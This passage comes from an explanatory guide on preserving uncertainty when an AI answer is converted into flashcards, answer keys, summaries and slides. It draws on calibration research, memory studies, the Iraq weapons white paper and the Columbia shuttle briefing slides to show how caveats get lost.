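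Checking claims against documents can catch an error the model makes consistently, because the evidence comes from outside the model. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only the supported claims pass. The model is also given a reference answer, which nobody has for a new question. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* instead runs a Google search for each claim and asks a model whether the results support it. Both checks depend on the quality of the documents, so a claim copied from an exaggerated press release will pass if the search returns that press release. For any claim that could do harm if wrong, a document check is still the best use of limited time, and it also fills in the source column.

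### Whether the model's own signals deserve preserving

If a model uses "probably" inconsistently, copying the word onto a flashcard may not convey how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan tested models on 11 sets of questions, telling them to hedge wherever they were unsure, and found that the same hedge could reflect very different levels of confidence on different sets. When Qwen3-32B used "likely", its average confidence was 0.57 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.96 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Its average confidence for "possibly" on SciQ was 0.86, which was higher than for "likely" on SimpleQA.

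The order of the hedges varied less across question sets than their values did, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For GPT-5, the average correlation between rankings from different question sets was 0.83 when unhedged sentences counted as a category, and only 0.33 when they were left out. Unhedged wording was not a reliable sign of confidence either. On SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences averaged 0.74, below the 0.81 for "most likely".

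These models gave short answers with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so hedges in a longer, more considered answer may be more informative. The results also concern only words that express degrees of confidence. They give no reason to distrust phrases such as "in adults" or "in two trials", which describe the evidence and can be checked by a reader.

Stated probabilities contain more information, though many are too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension but overconfident on logic problems. In one task, they guessed a person's age at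 death and gave the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. For the narrowest margin, one year, they put the chance at 34% but were right about 10% of the time.

More recent models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean documents and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models scored better than the human tester on multiple-choice questions, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident, so copying its percentages would somewhat overstate the uncertainty.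 Small models can be much worse. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average but settled only about 10% of the problems. Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, since this favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is also harder than rating an answer already given. Still, the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to settle.

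The order of a model's probabilities is therefore more reliable than their exact values. In the drug X record, the probabilities are a reasonable basis for checking D first, then C, then B, but the 99% for claim A may be too high. If it were as inflated as GPT-5.6 Sol's figures in the audit, the chance of a wrong date would be closer to 18% than 1%. Someone who has records of the same model's accuracy on similar questions could correct the figures, but a correction based on hard questions could make the figures for easy ones less accurate.

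Hedges are also worth keeping because they warn that something needs checking. If a check later settles the claim, the converter can change the wording and record why. Deleting the hedge without a check removes the warning while the claim is still unsettled.

### Words, numbers and fixed scales

Even if "likely" were used consistently, readers would interpret it as different probabilities. In a survey that Liu and Cohan use for comparison, the median reading of "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of answers fell between 65% and 75%. Other groups disagree more. *Words and numbers* asked 197 medical and journalism students to rate such words from 0 to 10. For "probably", a quarter of the journalism students chose 5 or lower and another quarter chose 8 or higher.

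Context can shift the meaning further. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, users of avalanche forecasts interpreted "likely" as probabilities from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high. A doctor who calls a side effect "likely" may be making a similar adjustment.

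One remedy is to give each uncertainty term an official probability range. The IPCC does this with a scale set out by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which also appears in the *Summary for Policymakers* for its Sixth Assessment Report. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of four of the scale's terms in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. One group read IPCC sentences with the scale available in a separate table, while the other saw the range beside each term. The table below gives the percentage of readers' estimates that fell within the official range.

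| Term | Official range | Scale in a separate table | Range beside the word | Drug X claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | not tested | not tested | A (99%) |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19 | 37 | B (95%) |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38 | 48 | C (70%) |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | not tested | not tested | D (40%) |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37 | 43 | |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16 | 32 | |
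| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not tested | not tested | |

Putting the range beside the word helped with every term, but more than half of the estimates still fell outside the range. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended, so "very likely" sounded less likely than it should have. The overlapping ranges may add to the confusion, since a 95% claim is officially both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap and match how people already use the words.

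In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use, which gives each probability phrase its own range with no overlaps. They asked 924 people what range each phrase covered and measured how far the answers overlapped with the official ranges. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the words. A link to a table or a pop-up label raised it only to about 40%, and about half of the people offered these aids never used them. Many readers would probably also not use a key on the first slide or at the front of a flashcard deck.

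Official scales also define the same word differently. "Likely" means 55–80% on the intelligence agencies' scale and 66–100% on the IPCC's, so a 60% claim is "likely" only on the first. Recording the number avoids this conflict, and the converter can add a word when writing for readers, as in "probably (about 70%)". If the answer gave only a word, the record should keep that word and leave the number blank until someone has a basis for one.

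Word choice also affects what readers pay attention to. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* explains that "unlikely" prompts people to think of reasons why something won't happen. *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), a University of Essex press release about this research on more than 4,000 UK residents, adds that such language can make the public think scientists are divided. For claim D, "may raise blood pressure (about 40%)" and "probably doesn't raise blood pressure" both fit the same figure, but only the first keeps a patient's attention on the risk.

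### What the record costs and when a shorter one will do

Asking the model for probabilities for the five drug X claims takes one extra message. Sampling ten more answers means making 50 comparisons, because each of the five claims is checked against each answer. Checking the claims against documents takes at least five searches, plus time to read the results. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to write its answers as single claims with a confidence for each, which would fill in the first two columns of the record with almost no extra work.

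Someone making a private deck can manage with a few notes: "adults, two trials" for B, "disputed" for C, "weak evidence" for D and "unknown" for E. Claim A needs no note once someone has checked the date. The IPCC guidance similarly lets authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. If the answer expressed uncertainty only through hedging words, sorting claims into three levels (firm, doubtful and unknown) loses little information, because models don't use those words precisely enough to support a finer scale.

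The full record is worth the effort when the artifact will reach people who never saw the original answer, when it will be converted several times, or when another AI agent will act on it. It is also worth keeping for any claim that could hurt someone. For drug X, a student with ten spare minutes should look up the blood-pressure reports and any new pregnancy studies before asking the model again about receptor R.

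## Flashcards and answer keys

Flashcard programs such as Anki rely on *spaced repetition*, which means they wait longer before showing a card again each time the student answers it correctly. The student recalls an answer and checks it against the back of the card, often months after last seeing the source. This works best when the back holds one short answer that never changes. *An Opinionated Guide to Using Anki Correctly* recommends "atomic" cards, so small that splitting them further would destroy their meaning. Some enthusiasts limit the question to five words and the answer to a single word or number. "Probably blocks receptor R, though researchers disagree" exceeds that limit, and the quickest way to shorten it is to keep only "receptor R", which removes the uncertainty.

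Self-grading makes the problem worse. Suppose the card for claim E reads "Safe in pregnancy? No". A student who answers "nobody knows" has given the best available answer but must mark it wrong. The program will then show the card more often, until the student learns to say "no".

The schedule also shows a card less often the better the student knows it, even if the answer on the card is wrong. If the first interval is one day and each later one is two and a half times as long, six answers in a row marked correct take a little over five months, and the next review comes eight months after that.

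An answer key makes a stronger claim than a flashcard because markers also use it to reject answers. If the key says "Blocks receptor R", a student who names a different receptor is marked wrong. If that claim is 70% likely to be true, there is a 30% chance that the key rewards a false answer, and it may deny marks to students who gave the correct one. Adding "probably" to the key doesn't help a marker who can award only one point or none.

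Doubt can also disappear before a model receives the material. *A Rapid, Reproducible AI-Assisted Workflow for Generating Course-Aligned Anki Decks* (Matov and DeSmet, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.2 made 17,222 cards for a biomedical master's program. In this workflow, a person first edits the lecture slides, which includes deleting "non-testable information". That person could easily delete a remark that a mechanism is disputed, since a question with a one-word answer can't test it.

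### A wrong card and the experiment based on it

*AI-generated Anki cards are risky and not to be trusted*, an article in the biology newsletter De Novo, describes uploading papers on reproductive and developmental biology to Claude and asking for five cards on each paper's main points. The author caught two errors in the first 100 cards. One card used yeast gene names for human cells, and the other was wrong because Claude failed to recognize a particular complex. The author planned to share the deck with colleagues but advised against using AI-generated cards on unfamiliar topics, where mistakes would be harder to spot.

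A third error got through anyway. The card named the right signaling molecule but reversed the direction of its concentration gradient during development. The author relied on the card when designing an experiment, but a colleague noticed the mistake before anyone ran the experiment. At a reader's suggestion, the author then gave the deck to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told it that there were at least two errors. Gemini missed the reversed gradient and called a correct card wrong. It failed to fix the faulty card even when the author pointed to it.

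This was simply an error. Nothing in the author's account suggests that the paper or Claude had expressed doubt about the gradient, so there was no warning for the conversion to remove. An instruction to preserve hedges would not have helped, because adding "probably" would not have corrected the gradient's direction.

The case does show what can go wrong when a deck doesn't indicate what to check. The wrong card looked just like the correct ones. A reference to the relevant passage in the paper would have let the author check the direction before designing the experiment. A confidence figure would have helped only if Claude had given this card a lower figure than the others, and nobody tested whether it would.

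Three errors in 100 cards, made by a 2025 model, are weak evidence of how often current models go wrong. Still, at that rate, about 500 of Matov and DeSmet's cards would be wrong. They report that more than 99% of the cards stayed in the decks with only minor edits, so fewer than 173 were thrown out. ChatGPT 5.2 may have made far fewer mistakes than the older model, or the people using the cards may have kept errors they couldn't recognize, and the retention rate doesn't show which.

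One reader of the De Novo post objected that professionally made flashcards contain errors too, often because someone has turned a nuanced belief into a definite statement to fit it on a card. Unlike the reversed gradient, this kind of error removes uncertainty.

### Whether models can recognize a bad card

Gemini's failure is a single anecdote, but a larger study also found that models are poor judges of flashcards. Ozzie Kirkby and Andy Matuschak (2026), in a report for the Memory Machines project, used about 1,500 labeled cards based on 93 sources. Each card was meant to capture a passage a reader had highlighted. Experienced flashcard users, mainly Kirkby and Matuschak, judged whether each card covered what the reader wanted to remember and whether its wording would bring back the same answer months later.

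Models reliably rejected cards on the wrong subject, but none exceeded 70% accuracy at separating usable cards from ones that looked plausible but would fail in later reviews. Even when models saw the best card beside three weaker ones, they picked a broken card about a third of the time. Training helped little, and newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

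Kirkby and Matuschak measured how well models detected particular faults in flashcards. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and rewards finding the faulty cards without flagging good ones. Models scored 0.87 at detecting that a card lacked context, but only 0.32 to 0.50 at detecting that a question had several valid answers. This weakness matters especially for uncertain claims. For example, "How does drug X work?" has this fault if researchers disagree about the mechanism. A converter that misses it will put one answer on the back of the card, and anyone grading with a key made from the deck will then mark the others wrong.

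The study measured the quality of cards but didn't check whether they preserved uncertainty, so a card could easily pass while presenting a disputed claim as fact. The labels also reflect the judgment of a few people, and nobody compared them with the judgments of independent human graders or with months of real reviews. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be differences of taste. That explanation is less convincing when the error is missing that a question has several valid answers, because whether it does is more a matter of fact.

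### What review does to a wrong answer

Recalling something correctly makes it easier to recall later, which is why flashcards work. Roediger and Abel point out in *The double-edged sword of memory retrieval* that trying to recall something can also help people absorb the information that follows, correct or not. People using a flashcard try to recall an answer and then immediately read one, so the card can teach a false answer as effectively as a true one.

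*Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) reports the closest laboratory equivalent of studying a wrong card. Columbia University students answered general-knowledge questions and, after each response, saw an answer in red for two seconds. They had to learn the red answer, which could be true or false. At the end of the session, they had to give the factually correct answer to every question. In two of the experiments, the students were not told whether the red answers were true. In another, they were told immediately and also saw the correct answer whenever the red one was false. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

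| Student's first answer | Red answer | Not told whether it was true | Told, and given the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 42–56% | 63% |
| Wrong | False | 2–3% | 55% |
| Right | True | 95–99% | 97% |
| Right | False | 69–87% | 99% |

The 2–3% figure is weak evidence of harm because these students had started out wrong and received no help, so they would probably have done badly anyway. The last row is better evidence. On questions that students had first answered correctly, one brief look at a false answer reduced correct final answers by 8 percentage points in one experiment and by 30 in the other. The drop disappeared when students also learned that the red answer was false.

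Metcalfe and Eich suggest that background knowledge protects people from accepting wrong answers. Suppose students are asked to name the largest state east of the Mississippi. A student who answers "Georgia" will probably reject "Texas" if told it is the answer, knowing that Texas lies to the west, while one who answers "Minnesota" may not know the geography well enough to object. This supports the De Novo author's advice to avoid AI-generated cards on unfamiliar topics, although the author missed the reversed gradient despite knowing the subject.

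Repeated recall can also make people surer of their mistakes. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed 56 people a film of a staged assault and interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. Half of them wrote down their memories four times in between. In that group, confidence in incorrect details rose by 6.5 percentage points, while confidence in correct details did not rise significantly. Both groups hedged and paused less in the second interview. The witnesses never learned which details were right, but a student with a wrong flashcard sees the mistake confirmed at every review. This could raise confidence further, though the study did not test it.

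Repetition alone has a similar effect on belief. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with about 31,000 participants. People rated statements they had seen before as about 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The effect was small, but it was similar for true and false statements.

People may remember a caveat less well than the claim it qualifies. Patson and Husband (2026) note in *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* that people remember function words such as "some" less accurately than content words, because they tend to retain the gist. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants who remembered a statement often forgot where it came from. Their estimated chance of remembering the source ranged from 2% to 37%, depending on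 the kind of statement and source.

Hedges may last better than source labels. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) reports that listeners were less likely to pass on hedged details, though its title suggests that hedges improve memory. It is reasonable to expect a hedge on a flashcard to help, but none of these experiments compared hedged and unhedged cards over months of review, so the effect on what students remember is still unmeasured.

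### Correcting a card that people have learned

Deleting a bad card does not remove what students have learned from it, and telling them it was wrong may not be enough. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, had students read passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu and take true/false tests. One false statement was that Joan took a vow of silence, when the passage said chastity. On a later test, students who had seen false statements after reading gave the false detail 19% of the time, compared with 3% for facts the first test hadn't covered.

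In a second experiment, students learned after each question whether the statement was true or false, and the rate was 15%. In a third, students also saw the correct fact, and the rate was 4%. Each experiment used different students, so the exact differences are uncertain, but showing the correct fact was clearly the most helpful. Someone who finds a mistake in a shared deck should therefore send out the correct answer, not just say which card is wrong.

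Students may also need to practice the corrected answer. People readily correct errors they were confident about once they see the right answer, but *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) reports that these errors can come back. Butler, one of the researchers, suggests in a Duke Today article on the study (2012) that repeatedly recalling the right answer may stop people from going back to the old one. Editing a card in Anki doesn't change its schedule, so a corrected card that was due in eight months won't come up for practice until then unless the user resets it.

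### What a false key does to those it grades

Researchers compare AI models using test sets with answer keys, and some of those keys have contained many errors. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of its questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the full set contained errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. These figures include unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer, as well as false keys. Corrected questions are now available and the test has become too easy for the strongest models, but a false key still distorts scores in the same way.

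If five entries in a 100-question answer key are wrong, someone who knows every correct answer scores 95, while someone who has learned the same five mistakes and knows the other answers scores 100. The best students or models may then appear to have stopped improving because they disagree with the key where it is wrong.

This is a particular danger when one AI answer supplies both the flashcards and the quiz. If the answer was wrong about receptor R, students who studied the deck will repeat the mistake and the key will count it as correct. High marks then show only that the students learned the deck. Basing the key on a different source, such as a textbook or the original trials, might expose the mistake.

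Test results can also reveal an error in the answer key. If students who do well on the rest of a test do worse than others on one question, its key needs checking. Several strong students giving the same "wrong" answer is also a good reason to check it. Both checks need a reasonably large class, and neither works if everyone learned from the same faulty deck.

### Writing the doubt into the question

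The simplest remedy is to ask a question that has a firm answer. The answer to "What did two trials in adults find?" will still be true if a third trial finds something different, whereas answering "How much does drug X reduce migraine?" usually means making a general claim. For claim E, the fact worth learning is that nobody knows. The table below applies this approach to claims B to E, leaving out the licensing date.

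| Claim | Front of card | Back of card | Answer-key entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | In two trials in adults, how much did drug X cut migraine? | By about two days a month | About two fewer migraine days a month in adults. No credit for extending this to children. |
| C, first card | What is the leading explanation of how drug X works? | It blocks receptor R | Disputed. Accept receptor R or another mechanism with published support. |
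| C, second card | How settled is it that drug X works by blocking receptor R? | Disputed; about 70% likely | Accept "probable" or "disputed". No credit for "proven". |
| D | What side effect have a few case reports linked to drug X? | Raised blood pressure; unconfirmed, about 40% likely | "May raise blood pressure." No credit for "raises it" or "has no effect on it". |
| E | What do studies show about drug X's safety in pregnancy? | Not known to be safe or unsafe; check for new studies by the date shown | "Not known." No credit for "safe" or "unsafe". Recheck before each exam. |

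On the second card for claim C, the answer is that the mechanism is disputed. People remember best what they practice recalling, so a student who only ever recalls "receptor R" gets little practice at remembering the dispute. An extra card adds to the reviewing, which is worthwhile for a disputed point that matters, but adding one for every claim would nearly double the size of the deck.

Longer questions take more time to read and can give away the answer. A student may also remember "two days a month" and forget "in two trials". For a private deck, adding "reportedly" or "thought to" to the question may be enough to show the uncertainty.

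A warning's placement may affect how well it works. In an exploratory analysis, Ye and colleagues found that repetition no longer made statements seem truer when the first version included wording such as "it is unlikely that". Separate labels had no reliable effect. The comparison rests on only seven results for wording and five for labels, and the cues indicated that statements were false or unlikely, not merely uncertain. It is therefore only weak evidence for writing the doubt into the sentence instead of adding a "disputed" tag. People may also forget the tag before they forget the statement. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* describes a "sleeper effect", in which people gradually forget the reason to distrust a message and become more inclined to believe it again.

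In an answer key, a "disputed" label is meant to keep markers from taking points away for a defensible answer, so it can work even if no student sees it. Accepting several answers takes more marking time and requires someone to decide in advance which ones are defensible. Software that accepts only one exact answer can't handle a disputed entry, but the teacher can leave the question out of the score and use it for discussion.

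On a true/false test, "Drug X is safe in pregnancy" can't be marked true or false when nobody knows whether it is. "Studies have shown that drug X is safe in pregnancy" can be marked false, but James and Storm's results suggest that some students will later remember the false statement. The feedback should therefore read "Nobody yet knows whether it is safe", not just "False". On a multiple-choice test, "not known" also has to be a wrong option in some questions, or students will learn to choose it whenever they see it.

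### Adding fields and holding cards back

Anki lets users add their own fields to a card, so a converter can copy the confidence, source and review date from the claim record into separate fields rather than the question. The confidence is most useful beside the answer. Wintle and colleagues found that many readers never opened a link or pop-up that explained a probability word, and many would probably not open a hidden field either.

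A review date helps catch claims that have become outdated. A new study could make "not known" false in the middle of an eight-month interval, and the spaced-repetition schedule doesn't adjust for that. Someone has to check the claim when the date arrives, so it makes sense to give dates only to claims that are likely to change. For drug X, that means claim E but not claim A.

Users can also keep doubtful cards out of study sessions until someone has checked them. Meyvis, in *Spaced repetition, APIs, and generative AI*, describes a flashcard system in which cards made by a language model must be approved before they join the user's library. Anki users can do much the same by suspending a card, which keeps it in the collection but stops it from coming up for study. Approval is only as reliable as the reviewer's knowledge, as the reversed gradient shows, so the reviewer needs to see the source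 as well as the card.

Holding a card back also means nobody learns from it, which matters most for a safety warning such as claim D. The rewritten card for D is better because it gives the warning without overstating it.

### What study tools let users see and set

Google's study tool NotebookLM, now called Gemini Notebook, can turn uploaded documents into flashcards and quizzes. Google's *Generate Flashcards or Quizzes in Gemini Notebook* lists settings for difficulty and the number of items, and a box for the user's own instructions. While studying, users can ask for an explanation of an answer, mark a card "Got it!" or "Missed it!", and delete cards. The page lists no setting or display for confidence, disputed answers or review dates. "Missed it!" records that the student failed to recall the answer, so students can't use it to report that an answer is doubtful.

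Google's launch announcement, *Educators and students can now create Flashcards, Quizzes and new Reports* (2025), describes the output as "grounded only in your source materials". Grounding is meant to keep out facts from elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that a card keeps its source's hedges. If the uploaded document is an AI answer, even a perfectly grounded card will repeat any mistakes in that answer.

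A user could type this in the instruction box: "Keep every limit and hedge from the source. If the source says something is disputed or unknown, make that the answer." Belem and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce distortion but not eliminate it, so the user should still compare the cards with the source.

Gemini Notebook can also export flashcards as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program. The user can add columns for confidence, source and review date before importing the deck into Anki or sharing it with a class.

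## Summaries and slides

A flashcard usually holds one claim, but a summary or slide holds several. The person making it has to decide which claims to keep, where and how to express any uncertainty about them, and what to cut to make room. Choosing the claims first saves effort because it avoids writing caveats for claims that will be cut.

### Choosing what to keep and what to cut

A summary should keep the claims that could change what the reader does. For someone thinking about taking drug X, those are the benefit (claim B), the possible rise in blood pressure (D) and the lack of knowledge about pregnancy (E). The licensing date (A) is the most certain of the five claims, but leaving it out would matter least. Choosing claims by confidence would keep the date and drop both safety points.

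AI-written medical conclusions often leave out points that matter. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a test built from about 9,000 questions answered by Cochrane reviews, which are expert assessments of medical evidence. The researchers split each expert conclusion into single facts and checked how many the AI's conclusion covered. OpenEvidence, a tool marketed to doctors, covered only about half, even when it could find the review online. These tools had to gather and weigh evidence as well as condense it, so summarizing may account for only part of the loss. Still, the result is a good reason to check summaries for missing claims as well as altered ones.

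If the text is too long, it is usually better to cut explanation than a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied how sure the answer sounded and how much explanation it included. Long explanations made people more confident in the answer than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

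The extra confidence did not come with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, people rated a right answer above a wrong one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for the bare statements. Guessing would give 50%. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and a specialist might well use an explanation to spot a mistake. For a general audience, though, cutting the reasoning from an answer does less harm than cutting the word "probably".

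### A caveat beside its claim or one disclaimer for everything

Writers often save space by stating every claim without its caveat and adding a line such as "Some of these findings are uncertain". The table compares a single sentence copied from that version with one copied from a version that keeps each caveat beside its claim.

| Claim | Copied from the version with one disclaimer | Copied from the version with attached caveats |
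|---|---|---|
| B | Drug X cuts migraine by two days a month. | In two trials in adults, drug X cut migraine by about two days a month. |
| C | Drug X works by blocking receptor R. | Drug X probably works by blocking receptor R, though researchers disagree. |
| D | Drug X raises blood pressure. | A few case reports suggest that drug X raises blood pressure (40% likely to be true). |
| E | Drug X is not safe in pregnancy. | Nobody knows whether drug X is safe in pregnancy. |

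Even someone who reads the whole summary can't tell from the disclaimer which findings are uncertain. Claims A to D are 76% likely to be true on average. A reader who spread the doubt evenly across them would underrate the licensing date by 23 percentage points and overrate the blood-pressure claim by 36. A general disclaimer is better suited to something that applies to every claim, such as that the AI answer named no sources.

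News stories based on press releases are a rough test of which caveats writers keep when they reuse a text. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested two kinds of change to the releases. One was to match the main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. The other was to add a separate sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect.

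Press officers could refuse the changes, and many releases in the comparison group already had careful wording, so the randomized groups differed little. Grouping the releases by their final wording shows a clearer contrast. When the release's main claim matched the evidence, 67% of claims in the news did too, compared with 39% when it didn't. When the release had a separate statement about cause and effect, 20% of stories included one, compared with almost none when it didn't. This grouping by final wording shows only a correlation, and careful press offices may deal with careful journalists. It suggests that a separate caveat is better than none but that most copies will leave it out.

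### The white paper on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published a white paper that took its key judgments from the estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two. In the extracts below, BW and CW stand for biological and chemical weapons.

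| Classified estimate | Public white paper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | A judgment became a fact |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard" | "Probably" covers only which agents, not whether production had begun |
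| "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | The hedge stayed, but the warning about thin evidence went |

The official in charge told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because the paper might appear without a named author. He called this a matter of style and thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything under it was an assessment. The heading therefore served as a general disclaimer, but anyone quoting a single sentence would leave it out. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

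The drafters could have dropped "we" and kept the doubt by using words such as "probably", which don't depend on readers knowing who "we" are. A public paper on the same subject in 1998 used "we" only once but included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". Some hedges of this kind survived even in 2002, when both documents said that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade".

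Some omissions had reasons other than style. The estimate recorded that the Department of Energy, whose staff were the agencies' nuclear experts, doubted that some aluminum tubes were for Iraq's nuclear program. The white paper mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed. Officials said they left such disputes between agencies out of public documents to avoid showing Iraq which cover story would be believable. Secrecy can be a good reason to leave out a source, but here it also hid that the doubters were the nuclear experts.

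The white paper would have been inaccurate even if it had kept every caveat. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes the committee's finding that the estimate's judgments on Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence. Some of the certainty had also been overstated earlier, when the estimate's writers summarized it in the key judgments. These said without a caveat that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst told the committee that this sentence needed one of the caveats in the body of the text. The white paper repeated the sentence, so comparing it only with the key judgments would have missed the problem. A State Department analyst added that many readers read only the key judgments, which is a good reason to put the caveats there.

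### What survives on a slide

Slides have several places for a caveat, and some are much safer than others.

| Part of the slide | Shown to an audience | Exported as an image or PDF | One bullet copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Seen first | Kept | Lost |
| Bullet | Seen | Kept | Kept |
| Small print | Often too small to read | Kept | Lost |
| Speaker notes | Heard only if the presenter reads them out | Missing from images, and from PDFs unless the user chooses to include them | Lost |

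Speaker notes stay with the editable file, but the recipient has to open them. Putting "blocks receptor R" in a bullet and "disputed" in the notes is therefore risky. Moving the whole claim into the notes is safer, because if the notes are lost, the claim and its caveat are lost together.

The title needs particular care because it shapes how readers interpret everything below it. If the title is "Drug X reduces migraine", readers may take the claim as general, even with a bullet below about the two trials behind it. "Drug X reduced migraine in two trials in adults" puts the limits where people look first.

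A caveat can also fail to warn readers even when it is clearly visible. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage using a computer model called Crater and presented the results on slides. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides, with criticism by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, but a manager could easily take the title as reassurance about the shuttle's protective tiles. The last line read "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". By that estimate, the piece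 of foam was 640 times the size of the test pieces. Later analysis reduced the figure to 400, still far outside anything the engineers had tested.

That last line undermined the title, because results from such small pieces might not apply to the foam. Tufte suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". The slide also spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullets, and used "significant" or "significantly" five times. The word described damage that could destroy the shuttle in one place and the 640-fold difference in another.

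The caveat was still on the slide, so the slide would have passed a check for missing caveats. The caveat's position mattered more as the material moved up the hierarchy. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, and the senior team managing the mission discussed the subject for three minutes. Someone who hears three minutes of a 40-minute briefing is likely to hear what was in the titles.

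The investigators blamed more than the slide. Managers had already refused the engineers' request for images of the damage, and the leader of the senior team's meetings hurried to conclude that there was no safety problem. A better title would have made the danger harder to miss, but it might not have changed the decision.

### How readers respond to different wordings

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one of several studies to measure this, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 responses. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" (68%) may therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too large to dismiss.

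*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person doubt with impersonal doubt. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, whether or not they were right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
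|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Doubt expressed in the first person significantly improved accuracy, while the gain from impersonal doubt could have been due to chance. The difference between the two was not significant either, so the study gives only modest support for preferring "I". People who saw no AI answers did best, which is unsurprising because half of those answers were wrong.

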